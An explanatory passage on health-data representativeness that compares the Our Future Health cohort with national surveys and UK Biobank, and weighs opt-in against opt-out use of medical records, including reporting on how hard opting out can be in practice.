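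*Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* (Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues, 2026) compares the health of the Our Future Health cohort with the Health Survey for England. Fewer participants smoked than in the survey (7.4% against 13.2% of men, and 6.6% against 10.6% of women), and lung cancer was less common than in national data. But participants were slightly more likely to report a long-standing illness (43% against 40%), and depression and anxiety were more common than in national estimates. The cohort therefore does not have a simple healthy volunteer bias. One possible reason is that the programme offers participants feedback on their disease risks in future, which may attract people who already worry about their health.

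In a statement published by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science in 2026, Raghib Ali, the chief executive of Our Future Health, calls the programme much more representative than earlier large cohorts. Smoking rates give this claim only mixed support. Men in Our Future Health smoked at 56% of the survey's rate, compared with 68% for men aged 45 to 54 in UK Biobank. For women, the figures were 62% and 55%. The comparison is rough because the age ranges differ. Our Future Health does cover a broader age range, since UK Biobank recruited nobody under 40.

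The cohort's size makes up for some of the imbalance. Straub and colleagues report that it has more than 40,000 Asian participants aged 18 to 39, more than any other British cohort. Black participants are 1.5% of those who have completed both steps, less than half their share of the adult population, but they still number 20,667. By the formula used above, that is enough for an interval of 0.83 to 1.20 on any outcome that affects at least 0.6% of them. An under-represented group can therefore have enough participants for a precise result, but those participants may still not be typical of the wider group.

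### Using records unless the patient objects

All of these methods ask people to opt in. A health service can instead use the records it already holds, removing the names and leaving out anyone who objects. This opt-out arrangement includes people who have no time to volunteer, never open an invitation letter or have no strong feelings about research.

An opt-out system biases estimates much less than an opt-in system, even if the same kinds of people are reluctant to take part, because so few people are missing.

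| Arrangement | Who is in the data | Share of the population covered | Risk in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 10% of people who stay well and 5% of people who fall ill | 9% | 8.1% |
| Opt-out | 95% of people who stay well and 90% of people who fall ill | 94% | 14.3% |

In both rows, people who will fall ill are underrepresented, because they are half as likely as others to join under opt-in and twice as likely to refuse under opt-out. But the error is 6.9 percentage points with opt-in and 0.7 with opt-out.

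High overall coverage can hide a serious gap. Suppose 1% of patients have a stigmatized condition, and half of them opt out because they fear exposure, compared with 3% of everyone else. The data would cover 96.5% of patients, but the condition would appear about half as common as it is. The patients with the condition who stayed might also have milder illness or fewer reasons to fear disclosure than those who left. An opt-out system also cannot supply data that nobody collected, such as watch readings or the health of people who never see a doctor.

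Medical records contain things people told a doctor in order to get treatment, and the ethical case for opt-in is that asking first leaves them in control of any other use. Silence is also poor evidence that someone agrees, especially if they never learned they had a choice. The case for opt-out is that a model trained on volunteers works least reliably for people who did not join, many of whom never made a considered decision to stay out. Patients also benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' records, so it is somewhat fair to expect most people to contribute.

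That case depends on people knowing about the use and being able to refuse it easily, without losing care. The reporter Alex Rosenblat tested how far these conditions hold in the United States by registering as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states. The Markup's *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (2026) describes her experience at one of them, University Hospitals in Ohio. Its forms allowed it to share her records through two exchange networks and to own any photographs or recordings it made of her. The hospital told her she could refuse each of these. To find out how, she went through 26 steps, used a notary and flew to Las Vegas. She reports that the hospital still would not follow its own policy on photographs and recordings.

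The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026) describes privacy forms that promise an opt-out but do not let patients use it. Refusing one kind of sharing may leave others in place. In *Tools for Sharing Your Medical Records* (2023), UConn Health warns patients that opting out of one exchange, Care Everywhere, does not affect its right to disclose their information by other lawful means.

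These reports mostly concern exchanges that pass records between clinics, and one reporter's experience cannot show how many patients fail to opt out. But if opting out of a training dataset also took 26 steps, mostly people with time, money, good English and a lot of persistence would finish, and everyone who gave up would stay in the data. The dataset would be more complete than one with an easy opt-out, and perhaps more representative, because it included people against their wishes.

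Obstacles such as mandatory recording can also drive people away from care. The Markup describes a Boston doctor, Shira Fischer, whose child needed a speech therapist in 2022. The clinic would not see the child without consent to record the appointments for use in training, so Fischer went elsewhere. A family with no alternative would have had to agree or go without therapy. If enough patients avoid a clinic or withhold information because of such conditions, its records become less complete for both treatment and research.

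A health service that makes opting out simple will lose more records than one that requires a notary, but it can partly make up for this by publishing how many people refuse in each age group and area. Developers would then know roughly which groups are underrepresented, as they do for UK Biobank from its invitation list, without using the medical records of anyone who refused.
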